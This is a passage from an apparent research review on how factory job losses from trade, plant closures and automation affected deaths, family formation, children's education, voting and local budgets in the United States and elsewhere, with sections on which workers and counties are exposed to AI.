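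Researchers disagree more about deaths from illness. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated the effect of Chinese imports on all deaths, apparently for the first time. Each percentage point of exposure added 222 deaths per 100,000 people over ten years, a rise of about 2.5 percent. That is about 22 a year, compared with the 2 or 3 extra overdose deaths in the Pierce and Schott estimate. The two teams measured exposure differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but overdoses alone could hardly explain the difference. Illness must have killed more people too, and Pierce and Schott found no sign of that. The NAFTA results support the broader effect. For Chinese imports, the evidence for an increase in overdoses is stronger than the evidence for an increase in deaths overall.

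### Car plants and robots

A plant closure is easier to date than a wave of imports. Venkataramani and colleagues studied 112 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants from 1999 to 2016. Of these, 29 were in commuting zones where a plant closed between 2002 and 2009, and the other 83 were in zones where every plant stayed open. At the start, the two groups had similar incomes, unemployment, education and opioid death rates.

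Five years after a closure, the exposed counties had 8.6 more opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 working-age adults than they would have had if they had followed the trend in the other counties. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 14.6, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20.1 deaths per 100,000, followed by older white men, at 12.8. The estimates for other racial groups were generally smaller, but these counties had too few people in those groups to rule out a substantial effect.

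The 29 counties belonged to only 10 commuting zones, so the result depends on what happened in a few places. It held in several checks, including one with a different comparison group and one for unusual migration. Venkataramani and colleagues also repeated the analysis in counties with less manufacturing, where a closure should matter less, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

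Robots spread more gradually and across many more places. In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found that from 1993 to 2007, automation raised mortality among both men and women aged 45 to 54. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths per 100,000 men in that age group and 4 more per 100,000 women. The country added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so these figures also roughly estimate the effect in a typical region compared with one without robots.

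Overdoses, suicides, homicides and deaths from heart disease all contributed, though the pattern varied by age and sex. This range of causes is broader than in the published Pierce and Schott study and closer to the NAFTA results. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that automation raised overdose deaths among working-age adults by 12 percent. *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*, a Center for Retirement Research article on a related paper by the same team, reported that automation accounted for about one in ten overdose deaths among women in manufacturing counties.

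The harm also varied with state policy. Automation had less effect on deaths among middle-aged men, particularly from suicide and overdose, in states with more generous Medicaid and unemployment insurance. It had more effect in states with lower minimum wages or with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Medicaid may have helped by paying for drug treatment in some of the more generous states. But states did not adopt these policies at random, and generous states differ from others in many ways, including their hospitals, incomes and drug markets. The results suggest that public support can reduce deaths, but they don't show how many lives a more generous program would save. East Germany offers another test, because it lost industrial jobs on a huge scale after 1990 while public income support was generous.

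### Was it job loss or the supply of opioids?

Overdose deaths may have risen because dangerous drugs became easier to get, regardless of what was happening to jobs, as Ruhm argued in 2018. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* (Cerdá, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2021) reports that average opioid prescriptions rose from 96 milligrams per person in 1997 to more than 700 in 2007. The inflation-adjusted price of pure heroin fell from $1,368 a gram in 1993 to $688 in 2008. Fentanyl, which is stronger and cheaper than heroin, entered the illegal market in 2013.

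National growth in supply cannot explain why deaths rose more in some regions than in others. Supply could explain that difference only if it grew faster in the exposed regions for reasons unrelated to their job losses.

When Pierce and Schott controlled for the number of types of opioid law that each state passed, the estimated effect of trade on overdoses barely changed. This is a weak test, since the laws date from 2006 to 2012, years after the overdose gap had opened. They also ran a much stricter test, comparing counties only with others in the same state and year. That removes any difference in state drug policy, but also much of the variation in exposure to trade. Overdoses still appeared to rise with exposure after 2000, though the estimate became very imprecise.

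Finkelstein and colleagues used a better measure of local opioid supply, cancer deaths in 1990. OxyContin's maker first marketed the drug most heavily in places with high cancer rates, so these deaths predict where large supplies first arrived, and they can't be a result of NAFTA because they came before it. When the researchers allowed mortality to differ in each year between regions with more and less cancer, the effect of NAFTA on mortality was largely unchanged.

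The car-plant study is more open to the objection because Venkataramani and colleagues adjusted for national changes in opioid supply but not for local ones. If dealers or careless doctors happened to arrive in the same counties just as plants were closing, the researchers would have counted the resulting deaths as an effect of the closures. The plants closed in different years, which makes such a coincidence less likely. Venkataramani and colleagues warn against using their findings to play down the role of supply.

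Some of the strongest evidence comes from deaths that have little to do with opioids. The death rate rose after NAFTA among widows over 65, who were not typical overdose victims. Deaths from most major illnesses also rose, although some of the increase in infectious disease may have come from injecting drugs. In Mexico, Fernandez Guerrico found that municipalities more exposed to international competition lost factory work and had 1.5 to 2 more diabetes deaths per 100,000 people, an increase of 9 to 12 percent that opioid supply cannot plausibly explain.

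The supply of opioids probably explains why the harm in the United States so often took the form of overdoses, and why white Americans suffered most of them. Black workers without degrees also lost many jobs to Chinese imports. If job loss alone caused overdoses, deaths should have risen sharply among Black Americans too, but Pierce and Schott found no such rise. Cerdá and colleagues point out that doctors were less likely to prescribe opioids to Black patients than to white patients with the same pain. This may have shielded some Black workers from addiction. The comparison is not conclusive, because Black Americans live in fewer counties, which makes any effect on them harder to detect.

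Job loss could also have increased the supply of opioids in a region. In the counties most exposed to Chinese competition, more people received disability benefits after 2000, and applying for them could bring a laid-off worker to a doctor who prescribed painkillers. Nearly half of the disabled adults on Medicare filled at least one opioid prescription between 2007 and 2011, and almost a quarter filled six or more. Pierce and Schott suggested this explanation but had no individual prescription records to test it. If they are right, a study that controls for all local differences in supply would understate the effect of job loss, because job loss caused some of the extra supply.

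The evidence suggests that factory job losses raised death rates, and that the local drug supply affected how many of the deaths were overdoses. The overdose figures are therefore a poor guide to other times and countries. A region that lost the same jobs when opioids were scarce might have fewer overdoses and more deaths from other causes.

### How long before death rates rise?

The delay depends partly on how quickly the jobs disappear. Car plants usually closed within one or two years of the announcement. Opioid death rates in the affected counties were slightly lower than in unaffected counties before the closures, but higher two years afterward. The gap widened in each of the first five years and then leveled off.

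NAFTA's effects took longer because companies cut jobs gradually as tariffs came down. The table compares the most and least exposed quarters of regions.

| Years | Fall in employment rate | Rise in mortality | Rise per point of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2000 | 0.6 points | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2001–2008 | 1.8 points | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Deaths seem to have kept pace with job losses, because the figure in the last column hardly changed between the two periods. It would have been much higher in the second period if people had died many years after the jobs disappeared. The long delay after 1994 was mostly a delay in job losses. Averages over seven or eight years could still hide a lag of a year or two.

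Evidence from the Great Recession suggests a longer lag between job losses and deaths. Most of the job losses came within two years, but the effect of lost factory jobs on mortality was about four times as large in 2010–2016 as in 2007–2009. Some of that increase arises because the first period includes 2007, before most of the layoffs. The rest suggests that death rates stayed higher for years after the layoffs, as they did among the Pennsylvania men.

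Death rates can stay high for a long time. The overdose gap that opened after Congress changed China's trade status in 2000 was still there when Pierce and Schott's data ended in 2013.

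## What happens to marriage, births and children?

In the American regions that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports, fewer young women married or had children, and more children grew up poor or with a single parent. The loss of men's jobs drove these changes. Where imports replaced women's jobs, marriage and births rose.

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Marriage*, assumed that two people marry only if both expect to be better off. That requires:

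Output of the married household ≥ his output if single + her output if single

Output here means everything a household produces with its money and time, including meals, children and companionship. Part of the gain from marrying comes from dividing paid work and work at home. Suppose he can earn $30 an hour and she can earn $15. An hour of childcare costs the couple $30 in lost pay if he does it but only $15 if she does, so they gain if she does more of the childcare and he does more of the paid work. If his wage drops to $15, that gain disappears, though love and the wish for children remain. In this theory, his pay matters relative to hers, so a fall in her pay can make marriage more attractive.

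To explain why marriage declined among Black Americans from the 1960s to the 1980s, the sociologist William Julius Wilson asked whether there were enough men with steady jobs. He and Kathryn Neckerman counted the employed men for every 100 women. According to *Race, class, and marriage* (Ruggles 2022), this number fell sharply among young Black adults as their marriage rate dropped. Unlike Becker's theory, Wilson's also makes a prediction about births outside marriage. If women who cannot find a suitable husband have children anyway, more families will have one parent.

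### Men's jobs and women's jobs

To test these ideas, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, split each region's exposure to Chinese imports by sex:

Exposure of men's jobs in region r = Σ (share of r's jobs in industry i) × (men's share of those jobs) × (national shock to industry i), summed over all industries i

The formula for women's jobs uses women's share instead, so the two parts add up to the region's total exposure. The invented town of Alder had a total of 6.5. If men held 75 percent of its furniture jobs and 80 percent of its machinery jobs, 4.9 of that would fall on men's jobs and 1.6 on women's. In the real data, the two parts tended to rise together, but they differed enough to estimate their effects separately. Shocks to either sex's jobs reduced that sex's factory employment and had no clear effect on the other's.

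The table shows the effect over a decade of a one-percentage-point rise in Chinese imports as a share of the American market, which is about the average rise per decade between 1990 and 2014. The figures for women cover ages 18 to 39, except births, which cover ages 20 to 39. All changes except those in births are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Level in 1990 | Effect of total shock | If all on men's jobs | If all on women's jobs |
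|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women currently married | 53.1% | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Births per 1,000 women | 86.9 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Women with children at home | 53.2% | −0.7 | −1.8 | +0.6 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | 24.0% | +0.5 | +3.3 | −2.6 |
| Children in poverty | 18.0% | +0.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 |

The last two columns describe extreme cases, since about 60 percent of the actual exposure fell on men's jobs and the rest on women's. The opposite effects on marriage and births are statistically clear. The fall in child poverty after shocks to women's jobs could be due to chance, and the overall rise in unmarried motherhood is only borderline statistically significant.

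Unmarried motherhood became more common because motherhood declined less than marriage. The share of women who had never married rose by 1.2 percentage points, almost twice the fall in the share with children at home. Cohabitation fell too, so couples were not just living together instead of marrying. Some children who would have lived with married parents lived with a single parent. In 1990, 47 percent of children of single parents were poor, compared with 9 percent of children of married couples.

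Men and women lost factory jobs at similar rates, but men lost more work overall. A one-point shock lowered the total employment rate by about 1.5 points for young men and 0.9 for young women. Autor and colleagues infer that men also lost more jobs outside manufacturing, perhaps in industries such as mining that supply factories. Among 18- to 25-year-olds, women who lost work mostly enrolled in school, while more men neither worked nor studied. Some young men also left the region, went to prison or died, which further reduced the number available to marry.

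The rise in marriage after women lost jobs seems to support Becker's theory, since Wilson's concerns men's jobs. But shocks to women's jobs may also have slightly raised men's factory employment, which could increase marriage under Wilson's theory too. Shocks to men's jobs lowered men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's. Autor and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not separate the two theories. The rise in marriage also doesn't mean that women were better off, since some may have married, or stayed married, because they could no longer support themselves.

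Critics have questioned Becker's explanation more than the findings. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Economics of Family Behavior* accepts that marriage fell where men lost work but rejects specialization as the reason because, it argues, Becker's models have made badly wrong predictions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Bringing Home the Bacon* (2023) objects that marriage kept declining while young men's inflation-adjusted pay largely recovered from its fall between the early 1970s and early 1990s, even among disadvantaged men.

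That is a strong argument against men's pay as the main cause of the national decline, but a weaker one against the regional findings, which never implied that imports explained most of that decline. Autor and colleagues calculated that Chinese imports accounted for 2.4 points of the 16.7-point fall in the share of young women who were married between 1990 and 2014. They attributed a larger share of the rise in child poverty to imports, 1.6 of 4 points. Both estimates are national totals, so they are less certain than the regional estimates in the table.

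Bringing back well-paid jobs for men might raise incomes without restoring marriage. During the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s, marriage rates rose and fewer households were headed by single mothers. When fracking raised the pay of less-educated men in the 2000s, Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found more births but no change in marriage. Social norms may have changed between the two booms, which could explain the difference.

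### The same number of births, in different families

Robots had a different effect on births. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) found that total births did not change in the American regions most exposed to robots, but fewer of them were to married women. The study covered people aged 16 to 50 in 741 commuting zones from 2005 to 2016. It compared family outcomes with exposure to robots two years earlier, to allow time for couples to react and for pregnancies.

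The 2021 manuscript of the paper gives the sizes. Anelli and colleagues estimated the effect of one standard deviation more exposure, or 1.9 extra robots per 1,000 workers:

| Outcome | Average | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 41.2% | −0.4 points | −1% (not significant) |
| Divorced | 9.8% | +0.9 points | +9% |
| Living with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | +0.4 points | +10% |
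| Births within marriage, per 1,000 women | 33 | −4 | −12% |
| Births outside marriage, per 1,000 women | 19 | +3 | +15% |

These changes correspond to a large difference in exposure. Nationally, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose from 1.3 to 2.4 over the period. With an increase of that size, births within marriage would fall by about 7 percent and births outside marriage would rise by about 9 percent. The estimate of no change in total births is imprecise and is consistent with a rise or fall of roughly 4 births per 1,000 women.

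The results held when Anelli and colleagues left out people who had recently moved, accounted for Chinese imports, or removed the electronics industry, which contributed most to the comparison. Trends in the 1980s did not explain the results either, since regions that later had more exposure to robots saw slightly less growth in cohabitation and births outside marriage in that decade, the reverse of what happened after 2005.

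Employment in these regions rose by 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses for 1993 to 2007. Men's incomes fell by 5.8 percent. Women's fell by 1.6 percent, which was not statistically significant, and more women joined the labor force. Anelli and colleagues suggest that robots replaced well-paid factory work while service jobs grew. Someone tracking only the employment rate would have expected no harm to families.

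A count of births would not have shown the change either. If 1,000 women have 33 babies within marriage and 19 outside it, and those numbers become 29 and 22, the total drops by only one. To see the shift, researchers need to count births by the mother's marital status. They also need to know whether men or women lost earnings, because men's and women's losses can have opposite effects on marriage that cancel out in a regional average.

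Marriage is harder to track than births. The share of people who are married includes couples who wed decades ago, so it changes slowly even if new marriages drop sharply. Ruggles notes that the National Center for Health Statistics stopped collecting detailed marriage records in 1996. The main replacement is a Census Bureau survey that began asking in 2008 whether people had married in the past 12 months. Ruggles had to combine three years of answers to get enough cases even for national comparisons between Black and white men, and a single commuting zone would have far fewer cases.

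### Do the children recover?

Local job losses can reduce children's education and earnings decades later. *The Long-Run Effects of Recessions on Education and Income* (Stuart, 2022) studied Americans who were 10 or younger in 1979, just before the 1980 to 1982 recession. A 10 percent fall in earnings per person in the county where they were born made them 15 percent less likely to complete a four-year degree and lowered their adult earnings by 5 percent. It also made them 13 percent more likely to be poor as adults, according to the American Economic Association. People already aged 23 to 28 were barely affected, as one would expect if the recession disrupted schooling.

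Teenagers in Texas responded to the China shock in the opposite way, by getting more education. Smith (2024), in *Do Human Capital Adjustments Protect Youths from Structural Change?*, used state records to follow students from high school into college and work. Students in the more exposed counties were 4 percent more likely to enroll in a public college and 8 percent more likely to earn a bachelor's degree by age 25. They also took fewer vocational courses aimed at factory work. Young people who had already started work when the shock came lost an average of $1,248 a year over the next decade. Those young enough to change their education avoided more than 90 percent of that loss.

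A factory closure lowers a family's income, which makes college harder to afford, but it also removes the job that the student might have taken instead. In the exposed Texas counties, earnings of workers aged 15 to 24 fell by 18 percent, so students gave up less pay by staying in school. Smith suggests that this second effect was stronger in Texas because the factory jobs seemed gone for good, whereas families in 1980 could expect the recession to end. Texas also shares school funding between districts, which kept falling property values from cutting school budgets. The children Stuart studied were much younger, so their families had less money throughout childhood.

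In a study of all 50 states from 1995 to 2011, Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues compared job losses when people were 12 to 17 with their college attendance at 19. Pacific Standard's *How High Unemployment Harms the Next Generation* reports that fewer young people from poor families went to college after large losses. The decline was steeper for poor Black youths than for poor white youths, according to Duke University's *College Attendance Drops After Widespread Job Loss* (2017). In Brazil, *Trade Shocks and Social Mobility* (César, Ciaschi and colleagues, 2023) found that children whose fathers worked in industries more exposed to Chinese imports had less education, earned less and relied more on social assistance.

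The Texas results show that the next generation can escape most of the damage, but they come from one state with unusual school funding. They also depend on students being able to identify safer work. If AI were replacing graduate jobs as well, that would be harder for a teenager than it was for one who could see that the toy factory had closed. Extra schooling also does not always raise earnings. Smith cites research on the industrial Northeast in the 1920s, where students stayed in school longer after factories declined but did not earn more as a result.

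### Whose jobs are exposed to AI?

Women hold more of the jobs that AI could most easily automate. Fortune (2025), citing an index by the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute, reported that the most exposed jobs make up 9.6 percent of women's employment in richer countries and 3.5 percent of men's. In March 2026 the ILO found that 29 percent of occupations held mostly by women were exposed, compared with 16 percent of those held mostly by men. Women were more exposed than men in 88 percent of the countries studied, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026). Clerical work accounts for much of the difference.

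The workers least able to find another job are also mostly women. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines AI exposure with workers' savings, age, skills and local job market. It counts 6.1 million Americans in highly exposed occupations with little capacity to adapt, 86 percent of them women. A related book chapter, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), puts the total at 3.3 million, so the number depends heavily on the method. Neither figure is a forecast of job losses.

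If AI mainly replaced clerical workers and the pattern from the China shock held, marriage and births would rise and fewer mothers would be unmarried. That prediction may be wrong, partly because the China shock estimates are for women under 40, while many clerical workers are past the age of having children. Women's pay also matters more to families than it did in 1990, when the median young man earned about $13,000 a year more than the median young woman. When a wife who earns more than her husband loses her job, the difference in their earnings shrinks, and so does the gain from specialization.

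The shares of men and women in exposed jobs are also an unreliable guide to who would end up out of work. Men and women lost factory jobs to Chinese imports at similar rates, yet men's total employment fell more. AI could also replace software developers, lawyers and financial managers, whom Manning and colleagues class as highly exposed but well placed to adapt. Large job losses in male-dominated professions such as software could reduce marriage, as factory job losses did.

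If men and women lost similar amounts of income, Becker's argument about relative pay implies little change in marriage, while Wilson's implies a decline because fewer men would have steady work. Under either theory, births could fall if couples felt too insecure to have children. Such insecurity may have contributed to the steep drop in births in East Germany after 1990.

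## How do job losses change the way a region votes?

Voters in American regions that lost factory jobs to imports moved toward the Republican Party, and moderate politicians there lost ground. The shift in votes was usually small but could decide close races. British regions hit by Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union, and European workers exposed to robots supported the radical right more.

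These findings cover three outcomes that can occur separately. A region can swing from one party to another. It can also stay with the same party while replacing moderates with more extreme politicians. Or its residents can lose trust in government, which may lead them to stay home on election day or vote against whoever is in office. Researchers who only count each party's votes will miss the second and third outcomes.

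### Seats changed more than votes

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how the China shock affected elections to the House of Representatives. Congressional districts cut across commuting zones, so the researchers divided the mainland United States into 3,772 pieces, each the overlap of one county and one district, and gave each piece the import exposure of its commuting zone. They judged how moderate or extreme a politician was by the political leanings of the politician's campaign donors.

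The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. "Borderline" results are significant only at the 10 percent level.

| Outcome | Period | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Chance that a Republican wins the seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
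| Chance that a conservative Republican wins | 2002–2016 | +13.2 points (borderline) |
| Chance that a moderate Democrat wins | 2002–2016 | −11.3 points (not significant) |
| Donations from the left | 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Donations from the center | 2002–2010 | +12% (not significant) |
| Donations from the right | 2002–2010 | +23% (borderline) |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 point (borderline) |

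Republicans won more seats without winning more votes. Suppose their vote share falls from 70 to 67 percent in one district, rises from 49 to 51 percent in a second and falls from 30 to 29 percent in a third. Their average share drops, but they gain a seat. The estimates follow this pattern, with Republicans gaining votes in competitive districts and losing them in safe ones. None of these separate estimates is statistically significant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

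The effect on seats is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 23 points, and the wider margins of error that Adão and colleagues recommend for shift-share studies could easily include zero. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive." The evidence as a whole is more convincing than any single result, because donations, seats and presidential votes all changed in exposed places.

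One percentage point can decide a close presidential election. Autor and colleagues calculated that if the China shock had been half as large, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency. The calculation assumes that imports affected the election only through local votes, and the result reflects the closeness of the election more than the strength of the imports' effect.

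### NAFTA and the Democratic Party

The counties most exposed to NAFTA had been among the most Democratic in the country. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) found that they began to turn away from the Democrats in the mid-1990s, after President Clinton, a Democrat, had pushed the agreement through Congress. According to the 2022 draft by Choi and colleagues, by 2004 the most exposed quarter of counties had moved about 5.5 points toward the Republicans in presidential elections, relative to the least exposed quarter. A shift of that size would give Republicans a lead of more than ten points in a county that had been evenly split.

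That estimate shrinks when the comparison allows counties with fewer graduates to have their own voting trend. Choi and colleagues suggest that education is a proxy for opinions on trade, since people without degrees were more likely to oppose NAFTA. But the estimate would also shrink if these counties were leaving the Democrats for reasons unrelated to trade.

To separate these explanations, they used a survey that questioned about 750 people in 1992 and again in 1994. People who wanted limits on imports in 1992 were 8 percentage points more likely than others to move toward the Republicans over the next two years. About 26 percent of all respondents moved that way. The difference remained after they controlled for education and views on abortion, immigration, health reform and gay people in the military. Because the survey recorded opinions on trade before the fight over NAFTA, people could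 not have adopted those opinions to match a new party.

The survey is limited in a different way, because it measured support for import limits rather than job losses. It shows how voters reacted to a trade policy, and some of them would have reacted the same way if no local factory had closed.

The swing after NAFTA looks larger than the one-point shift after the China shock, although the two studies compare different groups of places. Choi and colleagues suspect that publicity explains the difference. The evening news on the three main television networks gave more time to trade and jobs in 1992 and 1993 than in the years before or after, and Clinton was NAFTA's obvious sponsor. Opening trade with China eliminated more jobs but received much less coverage. If they are right, the size of a political reaction depends on both how many jobs disappear and whether voters can see whom to blame.

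### Brexit and the European radical right

In June 2016 Britain voted by 51.9 to 48.1 percent to leave the European Union. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) calculated a shift-share measure of each region's exposure to Chinese imports from 1990 to 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. Leave's share of the vote was about 2 points higher in regions with one standard deviation more exposure. Leave exceeded half the national vote by roughly the same amount, but a comparison between regions can't show that imports decided the national result.

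Many Leave voters said that immigration was their main concern, but regions with more immigrants, or more new arrivals, were no more likely to vote Leave. The published version (2018) adds one exception, a link between the Leave vote and immigration from countries that had recently joined the European Union. Autor and colleagues cite studies showing that the far right gained more in French and German regions that were more exposed to trade with low-wage countries.

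Robots had a similar effect on individual voters. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that people more exposed to robots gave more support to the radical right. They estimated exposure from the occupations each person would probably have had in the labor market before automation, how easily robots could do those jobs, and how quickly robots were spreading in the person's country. Using current jobs would have missed people such as a machinist who lost his job to a robot and now drives a taxi.

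In a 2019 draft, Anelli and his co-authors also found that exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. Turnout rose in the American regions exposed to Chinese imports, although one might expect this kind of discontent to keep people from voting. The two results do not conflict, because they come from different countries and different shocks. The American figure also counts only registered voters, so it would miss people who had given up on politics and dropped off the rolls.

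### Material loss, lost status or group identity?

Material loss is the simplest explanation, but voters who had not lost jobs also reacted. In Britain, service workers in regions exposed to Chinese competition reacted about as strongly as other workers, though Chinese factories did not compete with them. Colantone and Stanig conclude that people respond to the state of their region's economy regardless of their own situation. That may understate the role of material loss, since factory closures also hurt local services. Retired people were the main exception, which fits a material explanation because their pensions do not depend on local jobs.

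Income support alone does not seem to prevent the loss of trust. In East Germany, where income support was generous, people who lost their jobs after reunification still had lower trust up to 30 years later, according to research that London cites.

People can also lose prospects while keeping their jobs. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) estimated "career value", the lifetime earnings a worker can expect from a given occupation and place, including the chance of moving up to better-paid work. They used more than 18 million resumes to trace how workers usually move between occupations. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values in a region by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss, and fewer chances to move up accounted for the rest. College graduates lost about as much as other workers.

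Donald Trump's share of the 2016 vote was about 0.67 points higher where career values were one standard deviation lower, after accounting for the Republican share in 2012. To exclude local causes, Petrova and colleagues predicted each area's career values from those of the same occupations in distant places. They are cautious about calling the result causal, and an occupation in national decline may employ people who favored Trump for other reasons. The estimate also covers every cause of lower career values, not just robots. It doesn't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of losing status, because a worker whose promotion is blocked loses both.

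Hostility to immigration may be one of the ways in which job losses changed votes. When Colantone and Stanig added voters' views on immigration to their analysis of the Brexit vote, those views predicted the vote strongly and the import shock predicted little more. But the import shock may have shaped those views, which were more negative in regions with more exposure to imports and had no clear relationship with the actual number of immigrants. In the robot study, the effect on radical-right support remained after controls for hostility to immigrants and for a sense of threatened status, so those attitudes cannot explain all of the effect.

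### Why the same shock moved groups in different directions

In the United States, the China shock helped conservative Republicans in areas where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic white, and liberal Democrats elsewhere. In the second group, the more exposed areas became 21.5 percentage points more likely to elect a liberal Democrat between 2002 and 2016, almost entirely in place of a moderate Democrat. Only about one district in seven was in this group, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a chance finding.

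Autor and colleagues offer two explanations. Job losses cut local tax revenue and increase the need for benefits, so different groups may compete for public money and each support the party it expects to favor it. Alternatively, hardship may lead people to identify more with their nation or ethnic group and less with their economic class. To support the second explanation, Autor and colleagues note that theories of this kind predict more support for trade barriers, and that earlier research found members of Congress from exposed districts voting for more of them, whichever party held the district. But workers who lost jobs to imports also have a material reason to want tariffs, so the evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

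The NAFTA results suggest a simpler account that doesn't require anyone's identity to change. Voters who opposed free trade moved furthest toward the Republicans if they were white men, lived in the South, opposed abortion or attended church every week. Many of them already agreed with Republicans on social issues and had stayed with the Democrats for economic reasons. When a Democratic president backed NAFTA, they had less reason to stay. A Black voter who disliked NAFTA just as much might still prefer the Democrats on civil rights. On this account, the direction of a swing depends on which party voters blame and what other reasons they have to support it.

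### How long did the shift take?

Voters began to move away from the Democrats during the debate over NAFTA, before most of the job losses. The political effects of the China shock appeared in stages. In exposed regions, Fox News, a conservative channel, gained about 5 percentage points of the cable news audience, with about four-fifths of its long-run gain coming by 2008. Donations from the left and right had also clearly increased by then. Republicans' chances of winning House seats did not change until 2010, when the surge in imports was largely over. They rose that year and stayed higher through 2016.

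A Democrat was president during all the House elections from 2010 to 2016, so the House results alone could reflect either a lasting preference for Republicans or a vote against the party in power. But exposed counties had already moved about 0.9 points toward the Republicans by the 2008 presidential election, when the outgoing president was a Republican. This makes it less likely that voting against the party in power is the whole explanation.

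Redistricting is another problem. Between 2010 and 2012, states redrew 425 of the 432 districts in the study. In elections that followed redistricting, about 16 percent of redrawn districts changed party, compared with 4 percent of districts that kept their boundaries. Autor and colleagues had to discard the party changes that coincided with new boundaries. Anyone who only counted seats would have mistaken many of them for changes of opinion.

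Votes are a poor measure of how much damage a region has suffered, because they can shift before the jobs disappear or years afterward, and the swing can favor either party. Britain's Brexit referendum came nine years after the import growth that Colantone and Stanig measured, but a single vote cannot show when opinions changed.

### Where AI-exposed workers live and vote

The American counties most exposed to AI lean Democratic. Of the 100 with the highest exposure, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, according to Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026). Those 62 counties hold 75 percent of the population of all 100, Fortune (2026) reported. They include Manhattan and Seattle's King County, where a large share of people work in offices. By contrast, nine of the ten states most exposed to older forms of automation had voted for Trump in 2016, according to an earlier Brookings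 analysis.

County results can't tell us how workers in jobs exposed to AI voted, since a Democratic city can have many Republican accountants. However, Fortune cites separate research that found Democrats more likely than Republicans to use AI and to have exposed jobs. Neither the county results nor this research shows that AI has changed anyone's vote.

If AI displaced many workers in these counties, a swing between parties might be hard to see, because a Democrat who wins Manhattan by a large margin would still win after losing several points. Discontent might appear first in primaries, with more radical Democrats replacing moderate ones, as happened after the China shock in areas without a white majority. In the suburbs of swing states, a shift of the same size could decide elections. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, who calls the exposed suburbs the "Wired Belt," told Fortune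 that their workers would be an unusually forceful political group because they write well and know how to reach their representatives. His forecast could prove wrong if these educated workers find new jobs before they organize.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the spring of 2026. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 20 percent of Americans thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19 percent chose Democrats. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that May, 65 percent of respondents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Unlike opponents of NAFTA in 1993, voters had therefore not yet settled on a party to blame. The polls also measure worry about AI in general, not just about jobs.

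The midterm elections of November 2026 are a weak test of AI's effect on voting. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and the counties most exposed to AI already favored the opposition, so a Democratic swing there could have happened without AI. A convincing study would have to show that exposed counties swung more than similar counties with the same voting history, and that they lost jobs before the swing.

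Opposition to data centers is a separate issue from job losses. Bove reports that companies have built many of them in rural areas, whereas the most exposed workers are concentrated in large cities. Opponents object to higher electricity bills and environmental damage, including water use and pollution. A rural county could vote against a data center for those reasons even if AI had displaced no workers there. Arizona and Georgia have both new data centers and many exposed workers, so a vote against AI companies there would be especially hard to interpret.

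## What happens to local taxes and public services?

American regions exposed to Chinese imports collected less tax and spent less on schools, welfare and public housing while more of their residents became poor. Federal benefits rose but replaced only a small part of the lost pay. Job losses from AI could put more of the strain on states and large cities that depend on taxes from office buildings and well-paid office workers.

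### From lost pay to smaller budgets

Local governments in the United States raise about 61 percent of their revenue themselves and get most of the rest from their state. Property tax makes up about four-fifths of the taxes they collect. When a factory closes, laid-off workers spend less, which soon lowers sales tax receipts. They also have less to spend on housing, so home prices fall. Property tax receipts fall later, because governments reassess homes only periodically.

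In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (2017), Feler and Senses traced these steps after the China shock. They added up the budgets of all the cities, counties and school districts in each of 722 commuting zones and tracked the totals from 1990 to 2007, using the same instrument as Autor, Dorn and Hanson. The table gives the working-paper estimates for an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, roughly the gap between regions at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

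| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Median home value | −5.4% |
| Median rent | −2.5% |
| Workplaces with 50–499 employees | −1.9% |
| Workplaces with 500 or more employees | −2.9% |
| Local revenue per resident | −1.9% |
| Local spending per resident | −1% |
| Spending on education | −0.9% |
| Spending on public welfare | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending on public transport | −2.4% |
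| Spending on police and fire services | No clear change |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

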